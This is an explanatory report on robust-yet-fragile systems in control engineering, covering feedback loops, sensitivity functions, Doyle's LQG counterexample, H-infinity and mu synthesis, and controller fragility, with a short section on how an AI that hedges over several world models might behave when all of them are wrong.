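# Robust-Yet-Fragile Systems: H-Infinity Control, Highly Optimized Tolerance and the Hedging AI

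## Feedback, model error and the possibilities a designer prepares for

A robust-yet-fragile system tolerates the disturbances its designers prepared for but is very sensitive to some others. The two traits often share a cause, because the mechanism that absorbs an expected disturbance can respond badly to an unexpected one. Control engineers worked out much of the theory for aircraft and other machines that must work reliably even though nobody can model them exactly. A hedging AI, which keeps several models of the world and picks actions with tolerable results under all of them, faces the same problem. Such an AI looks prudent, but it is harder to tell whether it stays prudent when all of its models are wrong.

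The phrase "robust yet fragile" is most closely associated with the control theorist John Doyle and his collaborators. *Complexity and robustness* (2002) lists it among the main features of highly optimized tolerance, Doyle and the physicist Jean Carlson's theory of how optimization against known hazards shapes a system. In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, Alderson and Doyle (2010) define robustness for a particular property of a particular system under a particular set of perturbations, so a system can be robust to one set and fragile to another without contradiction. Internet engineers also use the phrase. David Meyer brought its abbreviation, RYF, to a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, and *On the Complexity of Engineered Systems and Its Effect on Protocol Deployment*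 repeats the definition with the qualification "up to some limit".

### A feedback loop

Cruise control is a familiar feedback loop. A sensor measures the car's speed, and a computer compares it with the speed the driver set and opens or closes the throttle according to the difference. The car speeds up or slows down, and the sensor measures again. Engineers call the thing being controlled, here the car, the *plant*, and they use the same word for its mathematical model. The *controller* is the rule that turns measurements into throttle settings.

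The rule works even when the designer knows little about the car. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2008) simulate a controller that sets the throttle from the current error and the error accumulated so far. When the commanded speed jumps from 25 to 30 metres per second, cars with masses between 1,000 and 3,000 kilograms all reach it in about five seconds.

Feedback can also make errors worse. A loop is *stable* if bounded disturbances produce bounded errors. A microphone too close to its own loudspeaker howls because the loop between them is unstable. *Gain* is the strength of the response, here the amount of throttle for each metre per second of error. *Delay* is the time before a correction takes effect. A late correction does little harm if it is mild, but a strong one may arrive after the error has reversed and push the car further from its target speed.

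Engineers find out how much gain is too much by studying how the system changes waves. When a sine wave enters a linear system, a wave of the same frequency comes out, larger or smaller and shifted in time. The *frequency response* lists the change in size and the shift for every frequency. The letter L stands for the combined response of plant and controller, which is what one trip round the loop does to a wave.

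Åström and Murray work through the example

$$L(s) = \frac{3}{(s+1)^3}$$

where s = iω for a wave of frequency ω, and i, the square root of minus one, lets a single number carry both a size and a shift. At a frequency of about 1.73 radians per second the wave lags by exactly half a cycle, and L equals −3/8. The controller subtracts the measurement from the target, which turns the wave upside down. The half-cycle lag turns it over again. So the wave arrives back in step with itself at three-eighths of its former size, and it dies away after a few trips. Multiply the gain by 8/3, or 2.67, and it comes back at full size and never dies. With any more gain than that, it grows.

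That factor of 2.67 is the upper end of the loop's *gain margin*, the range of factors by which its strength can change before it becomes unstable. The range can also have a lower end, because a plant that falls over by itself needs a controller strong enough to keep it upright. Åström and Murray also balance a pendulum upright on a moving pivot, using a controller of adjustable strength k. In their model the loop is stable only for k above 0.5, so a designer who sets k to 1 can raise the gain without limit but cannot halve it.

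### What S and T measure

Two more quantities follow from L:

$$S = \frac{1}{1+L}, \qquad T = \frac{L}{1+L}, \qquad S + T = 1.$$

The *sensitivity function*, S, is the factor by which feedback changes a disturbance, compared with having no controller. Feedback shrinks the disturbance when the size of S is below 1 and amplifies it when the size is above 1. In the example above, L equals 3 for a constant disturbance, so S is 1/4 and feedback removes three-quarters of the disturbance. For the wave at 1.73 radians per second, S is 1.6. At its worst frequency S reaches about 2.2, so the same controller that removes most of a slow disturbance more than doubles some faster ones.

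T, the *complementary sensitivity*, measures how strongly sensor noise affects the plant's behaviour. It also determines how much model error the loop can tolerate. If the real plant differs from the model by some fraction at each frequency, and the unmodelled part is stable, the loop stays stable as long as that fraction is below 1/|T| at every frequency. For a cruise control in fourth gear, Åström and Murray find that T peaks at 1.14, so the car's true response could differ from the model by 87 percent at that frequency without destabilising the loop. At a higher frequency, where T has dropped to 0.195, the error could be five times as large as the modelled response. Engineers call the peak of such a function over all frequencies its H-infinity norm, and H-infinity control is a family of design methods that keep such peaks low.

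Since S and T add up to 1, no controller can make both of them small at the same frequency. In *Feedback Control Theory*, Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990) call this trade-off the main issue in design. Mikael Johansson writes in lecture notes on control that S governs the suppression of disturbances and T governs robustness to noise and unmodelled dynamics. A designer who wants strong correction at some frequency therefore has to know the plant well there.

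Delay makes matters worse, and anyone with an extendable pointer can feel it. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, show that for a person balancing a stick on the palm, the peak of T can never be lower than

$$e^{\tau p}$$

where τ is the delay between eye and hand and p is the rate at which the stick topples. With their typical delay of 0.3 seconds and an effective stick length of one metre, the formula gives about 2.6. For a stick a quarter as long it gives 6.7. Short sticks topple faster, and no skill in the controller makes up for the difference.

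A good gain margin may not make a loop robust. Åström and Murray construct a loop that stays stable if its gain rises by a factor of 266 or if its lag increases by 70 degrees, about a fifth of a cycle. Yet S peaks at about 3.7, and the loop oscillates badly after a simple change of target. Each margin tests one kind of error with everything else held fixed, but a small change in gain combined with a small change in lag can destabilize a loop that would tolerate either alone.

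### The ambiguity set

As the last example suggests, every designer chooses which errors to prepare for, knowingly or not. Doyle and colleagues make this choice explicit. They hold that no mathematical model is exact, so they treat the plant as one unknown member of a set. The set might contain every car whose mass lies between two values, or every plant whose response stays within a given distance of the model's at each frequency. In the second case, the distance grows at high frequencies, where models are usually least accurate. Control engineers call this the uncertainty set. Decision theorists, whose sets contain probability models rather than plants, use the term ambiguity. In this report, *ambiguity set* refers to both kinds of set.

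A controller is robust, in the strict sense, if the desired property holds for every plant in the set. Doyle and colleagues prove an exact test for stability: every plant in the set is stable if and only if, at each frequency, T multiplied by the largest relative error the set allows there is less than 1.

A generous set can reduce performance. In one of their examples, a plant's gain might lie anywhere between 0.1 and 10. To make the mathematics tractable, they cover this range with a disc centred on 5.05, which also includes plants that could never occur. A controller that protects against those impossible plants may perform worse on the real ones. Engineers call such a design conservative, and avoiding conservatism is a standing reason to draw the set tightly.

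No amount of data can settle where to draw the boundary of the ambiguity set. Doyle and colleagues write that a model would ideally cover everything the real system could ever produce, but that this is obviously impossible. The engineer therefore has to make a "leap of faith". If the truth lies outside the ambiguity set, or outside every model anyone considered, the result is *misspecification*.

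### Choosing for the worst case or for the average

An engineer who designs for every plant in a set is following a rule that statisticians know from Abraham Wald. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) describes Wald's approach of 1950 as a game against a malevolent Nature. The statistician picks an action, Nature answers with the state of the world that hurts most, and so the statistician should pick the action whose greatest loss is smallest. Counted in gains, this becomes *maxmin choice*:

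$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\ \min_{m \in M} V(a, m)$$

where M is the ambiguity set and V(a, m) is the value of action a if model m is true. *Expected-value choice* puts a probability on each model and picks the action with the best average.

Some invented payoffs show how the rules come apart. Suppose the decision-maker considers worlds A and B, and has never thought of world C.

| Action | World A | World B | World C |
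|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | 10 | 0 | −5 |
| Hedge | 6 | 5 | −40 |
| Stop | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With a probability of 80 percent on A, committing has an expected value of 8, hedging 5.8 and stopping 2, so the averager commits. The maxmin chooser compares the worst outcomes in A and B, which are 0, 5 and 2, and hedges. If C turns out to be true, the hedger does worst of all, with −40. The maxmin rule neither makes such a loss likely nor prevents it. The entry could just as well have been 4, because the choice didn't depend on the column for C. Had the decision-maker included C in the set, the same rule would have picked stopping, which scores 3 or 4 points less than hedging when A or B is true.

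The economists Hansen and Sargent, in *Acknowledging and pricing macroeconomic uncertainties*, distinguish uncertainty within a single model (risk), uncertainty across a set of known models (ambiguity), and uncertainty about each model in the set (misspecification). Maxmin choice over the known models deals with ambiguity but not with the possibility that all of them are wrong. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) states this as a theorem. Within the family of decision rules it studies, a decision-maker uses maxmin exactly when they are willing to bet on any event that all the models rank as more likely, even if they suspect that every model is false. Such a decision-maker dislikes ambiguity but acts as if misspecification were not a concern.

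The paper's remedy is to surround the models that someone proposed on their merits with a "protective belt" of other models. Hansen and Sargent (2023), in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, use penalties based on statistical distance, so that a model counts for less the further it lies from a proposed one. This helps when the truth is close to a proposed model. But the belt seems to be a larger ambiguity set with a soft edge, and a truth far from every proposed model still falls outside it.

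### Three things people call robustness

Much confusion comes from using "robust" for a guarantee, a slow decline and a recovery. The guarantee is the strict sense above, in which the property holds for every member of the set. Slow decline concerns what happens just outside the set. A cruise control tuned for cars of up to 3,000 kilograms may take longer to bring a heavier car up to speed, or it may reach a hard limit on a hill so steep that the throttle is already fully open. Recovery concerns what happens after control has failed, as when the driver notices and brakes.

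A guarantee over a set of possibilities does not imply gradual degradation outside that set, or recovery afterwards. Two controllers can pass the same test on the same set, yet outside it one may degrade gradually while the other becomes unstable at once. Recovery usually depends on parts that the original analysis left out, such as the driver.

### What a hedging AI might do when its models are wrong

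Would an AI that hedges against a set of possible worlds be cautious everywhere, or would it be confident but vulnerable when the true world is outside the set? This question has three candidate answers.

An AI that prepares for many possible worlds might be cautious everywhere. Actions that do well across very different worlds tend to rest on few assumptions, keep reserves and avoid irreversible steps. If so, these habits would also serve the AI in worlds it never considered. If this is right, designs hardened against one set of disturbances should usually hold up against others.

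The AI might instead be protected in the worlds it considers but vulnerable in others. Slack that helps only in unconsidered worlds reduces performance in the considered ones, so an optimizer has reason to remove it. The AI would then hedge with full confidence in its list of worlds, and strong protection within that list would be no evidence about its behaviour outside it. Cases in which the hardening itself created the new weakness would be the strongest evidence for this answer.

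The AI's caution might instead depend on a *fallback*, an action whose result is acceptable even if the models are wrong, such as stopping or handing over to a person. In the table, the fallback is stopping, which has a payoff of 2 in every world. But the maxmin chooser who considers only A and B rejects it because another action appears to guarantee 5. So something other than the AI's calculation over the set has to trigger the fallback, and that trigger must not share the models' mistakes. Alderson and Doyle recall the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, when a software fault crashed the main flight computer. The system switched to the backup computer, which had crashed moments earlier for the same reason.

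## From the optimal regulator to H-infinity control

In the 1960s and 1970s, control theorists had a standard method for acting under uncertainty, and it prepared for random noise but for only one plant. This was the *linear-quadratic-Gaussian regulator*, or LQG. The designer writes down a linear model in which a list of numbers, the *state* x, describes the plant's condition at each moment. For an aircraft, the state might hold its angles and how fast they are changing. Gaussian noise pushes the state around and corrupts the measurements. The designer then looks for the controller with the lowest long-run average of

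$$x^\top Q x + u^\top R u$$

where u is the control action, Q sets the price of errors and R sets the price of effort.

The solution has two parts. A *Kalman filter* keeps a running estimate of the state by running a copy of the plant model alongside the real plant and correcting the copy whenever its predictions differ from the sensor readings. A regulator then multiplies the estimate by fixed gains to get the control action. If sensors can measure the whole state exactly, the filter is unnecessary, and the regulator alone is called the *linear-quadratic regulator*, or LQR.

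LQG was optimal in theory, but it disappointed the engineers who tried it. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, describe a classified design study in which an LQG controller made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader jet recommended "common sense pragmatic techniques" to repair the theoretical design. Rosenbrock and McMorran had already complained in 1971 that LQG did not require a loop to stay stable when its gains changed. Safonov took part in the work that followed, so his account is an insider's, but Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, also recalls that LQG had relatively little impact on practical design.

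### The margins of the full-state regulator

Defenders of LQG could point to the robustness of LQR. If L is again the combined response of plant and controller, the size of 1 + L under LQR is at least 1 at every frequency, so S never exceeds 1. A loop reaches the edge of stability when its actual response equals −1 at some frequency. If the real gain is m times the modelled one, this happens where L = −1/m. Since L is always at least 1 away from −1, it can equal −1/m only if m is 1/2 or less. The loop therefore stays stable if the gain falls by nearly half or rises by any amount. A similar calculation shows that it tolerates up to 60 degrees of extra lag.

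Safonov and Fan credit the gain result to P. K. Wong in 1975 and the lag result to Safonov and Michael Athans a year later. Both results hold even when errors occur in every control channel at once. They also assume perfect measurement of the state and no unmodelled lag in the hardware. Without these assumptions, Bode's integral, a limit on all feedback, would force S above 1 at some frequencies.

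Aircraft designers still rely on these numbers. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares an LQR-based design with a rival whose margins are just as large at the flight condition tested. The argument for LQR is that its margins hold at every flight condition without a separate check. The aircraft also has an observer that estimates disturbances from the measurements, which puts a finite upper limit on one of the sensor gains, at about 40 times nominal. That limit is generous, but it shows that an estimator can weaken LQR's guarantees.

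### Doyle's counterexample

Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed with an example that no guarantee survives the addition of a Kalman filter. Until then, the question had been open.

The plant has two state variables and one sensor:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v.$$

A dot means rate of change, w is a random disturbance of intensity σ, and v is sensor noise of intensity 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². For this plant the optimal regulator multiplies both state estimates by the same number, f, and the optimal filter corrects both estimates by the same number, d:

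$$f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

With q = σ = 60, both are 10.

Now suppose that the real actuator is 1 + δ times as strong as the model's. The filter's copy of the plant still contains the old strength. The loop's behaviour depends on the roots of its *characteristic polynomial*, which give the rates at which disturbances grow or die away:

$$s^4 + 16s^3 + 66s^2 + (16 + 200\delta)s + (1 - 100\delta).$$

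The loop is stable if every root has a negative real part. When the model is exact, δ is zero and the polynomial factors into (s² + 8s + 1)². Its roots are about −0.13 and −7.87, each occurring twice, so the loop is stable and the roots show no sign of danger.

For stability the last coefficient has to be positive, so δ must be below 0.01. The Routh–Hurwitz test, a standard check on the coefficients, supplies the lower limit:

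$$16384 + 230400\,\delta - 40000\,\delta^2 > 0,$$

which requires δ to be above about −0.070. The loop is therefore stable only for gains between about 0.930 and 1.010 of nominal. An actuator slightly more than 1 percent too strong lets the plant drift away steadily, and one slightly more than 7 percent too weak sets off a slow, growing oscillation.

If sensors measured both state variables, the same regulator gains would give the polynomial s² + (8 + 10δ)s + 1. That loop is stable for any actuator gain above 0.2 times nominal. So the plant is not especially hard to control, and the filter introduces the fragility. When the actuator is stronger than modeled, the plant moves further than the filter predicts, and the filter corrects its estimate as if noise had caused the difference. The regulator then acts on that estimate.

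S and T show how close the design was to failure. For a constant signal, L is −100/101, so 1 + L is 1/101, S is 101 and T is −100. A loop tolerates relative errors smaller than 1/|T|, which here is 1/100, exactly the upper limit found above. An engineer who plotted S or T would have seen the problem at once, but the LQG cost, which averages over noise, does not penalize it.

No choice of q and σ lets the gain rise by more than 6.25 percent, because the upper gain limit is 1 + 1/(fd) and f and d are always greater than 4. Doyle noted that the margins shrink as the design penalizes control effort less or assumes a larger disturbance, although designers had regarded both changes as practical ways to improve a loop's sensitivity. Plants that are stable by themselves can have the same problem. Doyle concluded only that designers using LQG must check the margins of every design, as their predecessors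 did.

### Getting the margins back

Doyle also suggested a repair by designing the filter for invented noise, which grew into a method called *loop transfer recovery*. *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025) traces considerable research in the 1980s back to the counterexample.

The same plant shows how recovery works. If the regulator gains stay at 10 but the filter is designed as though the disturbance entered only through the actuator, still with intensity 60, the stable range widens to about 0.69 to 1.13 times nominal. Raising the assumed intensity to one million widens it to roughly 0.27 to 3.1, and it approaches the full-state range as the intensity increases further. Part of the extreme narrowness in Doyle's example comes from its unusual disturbance, which pushes both state variables equally.

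The drawback of recovery is greater sensitivity to sensor noise. The filter's two correction gains rise from about 6 and 13 to about 47 and 1,046, so each measurement error has a much larger effect on the estimate. The filter is also no longer optimal for the noise that actually occurs. Recovery makes the loop tolerate plant errors that the LQG problem leaves out, but it does so indirectly, by using a false description of the noise. A more direct approach would include the plant errors in the problem.

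### One number for a set of plants

Zames (1981), in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, proposed such an approach. LQG assumes that the disturbance has a single known power spectrum, but Zames pointed out that designers often know only that it belongs to some set. In audio equipment, for instance, the disturbance may be any one of many narrow-band signals between 20 and 20,000 hertz. Zames treated plant errors the same way. The true plant could be anywhere in a "ball" around the nominal one, and feedback was meant to shrink the ball. He showed that uncertainty about the plant reduces what feedback can achieve.

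To work with such sets, Zames measured systems by their H-infinity norm:

$$\|G\|_\infty = \sup_\omega |G(i\omega)|.$$

For a system with several inputs and outputs, the size of G at each frequency means the largest amplification it gives to any combination of inputs. The H stands for Hardy space, a class of functions that describes stable systems, and the infinity sign indicates a maximum. LQG amounts to minimizing a different measure, the H2 norm, which for one input and one output is

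$$\|G\|_2 = \left(\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} |G(i\omega)|^2\, d\omega\right)^{1/2}.$$

The H2 norm gives the typical size of the output when the input is white noise, which contains all frequencies equally. A resonance that amplifies signals 100 times over a band only a millionth of a radian per second wide adds almost nothing to the integral over frequency that defines this norm. The H-infinity norm is the largest amplification at any frequency, so the same resonance makes it at least 100.

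Minimizing the peak of S alone doesn't lead to a useful controller. Every real plant stops responding at high enough frequencies, where feedback has no effect and S approaches 1. The peak therefore can't be below 1, and a stable plant has a peak of exactly 1 with the controller switched off. Zames therefore multiplied S by a weight that is large where disturbances matter and small elsewhere, and minimized the peak of the product. Much of the designer's judgement in an H-infinity problem goes into choosing the weights, because they determine which disturbances and errors count.

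### The small-gain theorem in both directions

The peak norm is useful because when a signal passes through two systems, the combined amplification is at most the product of their norms. If two stable systems are connected in a loop and that product is less than 1, the signal shrinks on every trip round, so the loop is stable. This is the *small-gain theorem*, which came out of work by Zames and Irwin Sandberg on nonlinear systems in the 1960s. Safonov and Fan recall that in 1975 control theorists still saw it as an "exotic plaything".

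To apply it to model error, write the real plant as P(1 + Δ), where P is the model and Δ a stable relative error. The quantity that decides stability then splits into two factors:

$$1 + L(1+\Delta) = (1+L)(1+T\Delta).$$

The stability of the original loop accounts for the factor 1 + L. The remaining loop, made of T and Δ, is stable whenever the norm of T times the norm of Δ is less than 1, so the designer needs to know only the norm of Δ.

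This test has a converse, without which it might be a cautious one that rejects many good controllers. There is a stable error that equals −1/T at the frequency where T is largest and is no larger at any other frequency. With that error, 1 + TΔ is zero at that frequency, and a wave of that frequency goes round the loop forever at full size. So to tolerate *every* stable error up to a given size, it is necessary as well as sufficient to keep the norm of T below the reciprocal of that size. Doyle regarded this necessity as what robust control added to the older theorem. It turned attention to whether the set of errors included some that could never happen.

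### Two equations and a worst-case opponent

Zames had stated the problem and solved simple cases. A general solution existed by 1984, but it required solving several increasingly large equations and tended to produce very complicated controllers. In *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and colleagues (1989) replaced it with formulas almost as simple as those of LQG.

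They collect all external signals, including disturbances, sensor noise and commands, into one input w, and all errors that matter into one output z. The designer picks a number γ and asks for a stabilizing controller that keeps the norm of the path from w to z below γ. Such a controller exists exactly when two matrix equations, called Riccati equations, have suitable solutions X and Y:

$$A^\top X + XA + C_1^\top C_1 - X\left(B_2B_2^\top - \gamma^{-2}B_1B_1^\top\right)X = 0$$

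$$AY + YA^\top + B_1B_1^\top - Y\left(C_2^\top C_2 - \gamma^{-2}C_1^\top C_1\right)Y = 0$$

and when a third condition links them:

$$\rho(XY) < \gamma^2.$$

Here A describes how the state evolves by itself, B₁ and B₂ how disturbances and control enter, C₁ which errors count, and C₂ what the sensors measure. X belongs to the control problem and Y to the estimation problem. "Suitable" means that both solutions are positive semidefinite and lead to stable motion. ρ is the size of the largest eigenvalue. The coupling condition is needed because control and estimation may each be possible at a given γ even when combining them is not. As γ falls, this condition usually fails first.

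No formula gives the smallest achievable γ, so the designer searches for it by trying a value, lowering it if the conditions hold or raising it if they fail, and repeating. As γ grows without limit, the terms in γ⁻² vanish and the controller reduces to the LQG controller.

Doyle and colleagues also describe the problem as a game. One player chooses the control to make the error small. The other chooses the disturbance to make the error large, but loses γ² points for each unit of disturbance energy. This is Wald's minimax rule again, with a penalty on the size of the disturbance. The controller's estimator is also designed on the assumption that the worst disturbance is acting, whereas the LQG filter is designed for noise with an average of zero.

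The smallest possible example has one state variable, which the sensors measure exactly, so that only the equation for X is needed:

$$\dot x = x + u + w.$$

Left alone, this plant runs away exponentially. If the designer counts both x and u as errors, the equation becomes

$$(1-\gamma^{-2})X^2 - 2X - 1 = 0$$

and the controller is u = −Xx. With γ at infinity, X is 2.41, the LQR answer. At γ = 2 it is 3.10, and at γ = 1.125 it has reached 10. At γ = 1 the equation has no positive solution, so no controller can do that well. The worst disturbance is w = Xx/γ², which always pushes the plant in the direction in which it is already running away. As the designer demands a tighter guarantee, the hypothetical opponent pushes harder and the controller has to respond more strongly.

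### Several errors at once

A real plant may have a weak actuator, a slow sensor and an uncertain mass, each in a different place. The small-gain test, applied to all of them as one block, also protects against imaginary errors in which, say, the sensor's fault leaks into the actuator. The *structured singular value*, μ, removes those. For a system M and errors Δ that have the permitted structure and a size of at most 1,

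$$\mu(M) = \frac{1}{\min\{k : \det(I - kM\Delta) = 0\}}$$

where the minimum runs over all such errors and k is the factor by which one must scale them before the loop loses stability. If μ is below 1 at every frequency, every permitted combination is safe. According to Safonov and Fan, Safonov had defined the reciprocal of this quantity by 1980, and Doyle gave μ its name and letter in 1982. A performance requirement can enter the same test disguised as one more uncertain component. In *Gain-Scheduled Passive Fault-Tolerant Control Design for Dual-System UAV Transition Flight* (2025), a drone's controller passes at most design points, with changes in airspeed and partly failed actuators in the set, but μ exceeds 1 at a few points for roll and yaw, so the guarantee does not extend to them.

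### Where the guarantee ends

The one-variable plant above has the transfer function 1/(s − 1), and with a constant gain k,

$$T(s) = \frac{k}{s + k - 1}, \qquad \|T\|_\infty = \frac{k}{k-1}.$$

For k = 2 the norm of T is 2, so by the small-gain theorem the loop remains stable under any stable relative error that stays below 0.5 at all frequencies. This limit is exact, and a simple loss of actuator strength can reach it. If the actuator loses half its strength, the effective gain falls to 1, which only just cancels the plant's unstable growth, and any further loss makes the loop unstable. Some errors beyond the limit still leave the loop stable. For example, it would be stable with ten times its nominal gain, a relative error of 9.

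Now raise k to 10, the value that the game produced at γ = 1.125. The norm of T falls to 1.11, and the tolerated loss of gain rises to 90 percent. The tolerated lag improves too. But suppose that the control takes effect slightly late, a possibility that the model leaves out. With gain k, the loop can bear a delay of

$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{\arccos(1/k)}{\sqrt{k^2-1}}.$$

| Gain k | Norm of T | Tolerated loss of gain | Tolerated extra lag | Tolerated delay |
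|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 50% | 60° | 0.60 s |
| 10 | 1.11 | 90% | 84° | 0.15 s |

Every conventional measure of robustness improves or stays the same, but the tolerated delay falls to a quarter of its earlier value. It falls because the stronger controller responds to much faster signals, and a fixed delay shifts the phase of a fast signal more than that of a slow one. The frequency at which the loop gain is one rises from 1.7 to 9.9 radians per second. At that higher frequency, even a phase margin of 84 degrees allows only 0.15 seconds of delay.

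This delay lies outside the set that the designer prepared for. Relative to the model, a delay τ is an error of size

$$|e^{-i\omega\tau} - 1| = 2\left|\sin\frac{\omega\tau}{2}\right|$$

which reaches 2 at the frequency π/τ. Shortening the delay moves that peak to a higher frequency but never lowers it. A set that caps the error at 0.5 for all frequencies, or at 0.9, therefore contains no delay at all, however short. The loop with k = 2 could withstand 0.60 seconds because its T happens to be small at the frequencies where the error is large. Nothing in the design required that, and raising k took most of it away.

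An optimizer that minimized only the norm of T would raise k without limit, because k/(k − 1) keeps falling towards 1. The tolerated delay, which is about π/(2k) for large k, would then shrink towards zero. Here, raising the gain protects against a weak actuator but makes the loop more vulnerable to delay.

The theory can handle delay if the designer thinks of it. The cap on the error can vary with frequency, as in the test from Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum's textbook. If the designer draws the cap to cover all delays up to some length, the test certifies delays of up to about 0.59 seconds for k = 2 and 0.14 seconds for k = 10, close to the true limits. The designer would then see that raising k reduces the delay the system can tolerate. The flaw in this example is the flat set, which is easy to state but leaves out delay, which is common. It also leaves out errors in the controller's own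 coefficients, which can be just as dangerous.

Both controllers are also LQR designs for some choice of weights, so both have the guarantees of the 1970s. This may help explain why Doyle wrote in 1996 that those guarantees had been "of no practical value" and that the idea of guaranteed margins was "a bit silly".

### What the single norm gave up

Doyle said of the H-infinity norm, "We compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything." Most real disturbances spread over many frequencies, and the H2 norm describes their effect well. The H-infinity norm instead measures the effect of a disturbance with all its energy at the loop's worst frequency. Doyle conceded that this would seem misguided if it did not let engineers treat noise and plant error in the same calculation. Engineers had adopted the norm mainly for robust stability, and using it meant treating noise as worst-case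 too.

The compromise matters when the designer cares about average noise. LIGO, the observatory that detects gravitational waves, has more than 300 controllers at each detector, and at low frequencies the noise they inject limits what it can observe. MacMillan and McCuller (2026), in *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, designed controllers for a model of one of LIGO's mirror-alignment loops. Pure LQG gave the least noise, but its loops tolerated less than 10 degrees of extra lag, while engineers usually want at least 30. In some designs the closed-loop response peaked at about 70 times its value for constant signals. Doyle's paper, whose abstract MacMillan and McCuller quote, had identified this kind of fragility in LQG nearly fifty years earlier.

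MacMillan and McCuller used the H-infinity norm as a limit. They capped the peak of the closed-loop response at a chosen γ and looked for the least noisy controller under that cap. Pure H-infinity design would not have solved their problem, because it does not guarantee low average noise. At the smallest achievable γ, the controller is also unique, which leaves no freedom to reduce noise. A loop with a cap of γ tolerates an extra lag of at least about 1/γ radians, so a γ of 1.27 corresponds to 45 degrees. Noise rose as they tightened the cap, but at the same tolerance for lag as LIGO's hand-tuned controller, their model predicted up to ten times less loss of detection range and up to about four times less mirror motion.

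Controllers of this mixed kind date from the late 1980s. They minimize the expected cost while limiting the worst case over a chosen set of errors. This seems closer to what engineers usually want than either pure method, but the limit covers only the errors in that set.

### H-infinity methods in 2025 and 2026

Engineers now use H-infinity methods for many kinds of machine. The 1989 formulas give a controller as complex as the plant and all its weights together. Engineers often want a simple structure with a few adjustable gains, so newer algorithms search for the best gains within a structure that the engineer fixes in advance. *Improving Incremental Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Robustness Using Robust Control in Aerial Robotics* (2025) does this with a standard MATLAB command. *A Unified Control Architecture for Macro-Micro Manipulation* (2026) applies the approach to a manufacturing robot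 that must press on a workpiece with an accurate force without overspeeding its motor. *An Active Fault-Tolerant Online Control Allocation Scheme for a Dual-System UAV* (2025) tunes the controller this way for a drone that changes between modes of flight, then uses μ to check stability when actuators fail. Electrical engineers also use H-infinity methods, as in *H∞ Grid-Forming Control in DC Microgrids* (2026). Software for these methods has become easier to get. For example, *dkpy* (2025) is a free Python package for μ analysis and design.

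Other researchers are changing what the ambiguity set contains or how a designer obtains it. *Worst-case search in constrained uncertainty space for robust H-infinity synthesis* (2025) searches a restricted set for the most damaging plants. *Stochastic Robust Linear W-infinity Control via Dynamic Output Feedback* (2026) keeps the worst-case opponent but adds random noise, so the two players compete over an expected value. *Model-Based Koopman-Galerkin Lifting for Guaranteed H-Infinity Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) represents a nonlinear plant as a larger linear system to which the standard synthesis applies. *Data-Driven Structured Control for Continuous-Time LTI Systems* (2026) computes the controller from recorded data instead of a model. These methods extend the guarantee to plants that the 1989 theory did not cover, but each still depends on assumptions about which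 plants and disturbances are possible.

Data might seem to offer a way round Doyle's counterexample, since a controller could learn the true actuator strength. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, worked out how much data that takes. For one unknown parameter and N recorded runs of the plant, they proved that the average extra cost of a learned controller, compared with the optimal one, is at least

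$$\frac{1}{4N}\cdot\frac{H}{I}$$

for the hardest plant in a small neighbourhood of the nominal one, once N is large enough. H measures how steeply the cost rises when the designer gets the parameter slightly wrong, and I measures how much each run reveals about it.

They then applied the bound to a close relative of Doyle's plant in which the actuator's strength is unknown. A parameter σ sets both the sensor noise and the penalty on control effort. As σ shrinks, H grows like 2048σ^(−3/2), while I, for data from a fixed controller, approaches a constant. Making σ 100 times smaller therefore raises the lower bound on the extra cost about 1,000 times, and offsetting that increase takes about 1,000 times as many runs. The same designs that Doyle showed in 1978 could be destabilized by a small modelling error thus also take a very large number of runs to learn.

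The bound applies to every algorithm that turns a batch of data into a fixed, linear, stabilizing controller, but not to controllers that keep adapting while they run. Lee and colleagues also found that, with enough data, no method of this type does better than estimating the parameter and designing as though the estimate were exact. But this result assumes that the real plant belongs to the family of models whose parameter the designer is estimating. An unmodelled delay would violate that assumption, and more data would then give a more precise estimate of a parameter in the wrong model.

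## A controller that tolerates large gain increases and fails at a tiny decrease

Many engineers turned to H-infinity design because of the fragility Doyle had found in LQG. In *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997) argued that H-infinity design could produce fragile controllers too. They took published examples, including H-infinity and μ designs, and changed the controller's coefficients while keeping the plant fixed. In some cases a vanishingly small change made the loop unstable.

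Control theorists call this *controller fragility*. It matters because nobody builds a controller exactly as designed. *Fragility Analysis of Data-Driven Feedback Gains* (Li, Shakouri and Camlibel, 2025) lists rounding errors, limited word length and finite instrument precision among the causes of error. Engineers may also want to retune a controller later.

### The first example

The plant in Keel and Bhattacharyya's first example is

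$$G(s) = \frac{s-1}{s^2-s-2} = \frac{s-1}{(s+1)(s-2)}.$$

The factor s − 2 in the denominator gives the plant an *unstable pole*, which makes its output grow like e^(2t) without control. The factor s − 1 in the numerator is an *unstable zero*, so an input growing like e^t produces no matching growth in the output. An unstable zero close to an unstable pole makes a plant hard to control, and Lee and colleagues note that some plants with unstable zeros lack robustness under any controller.

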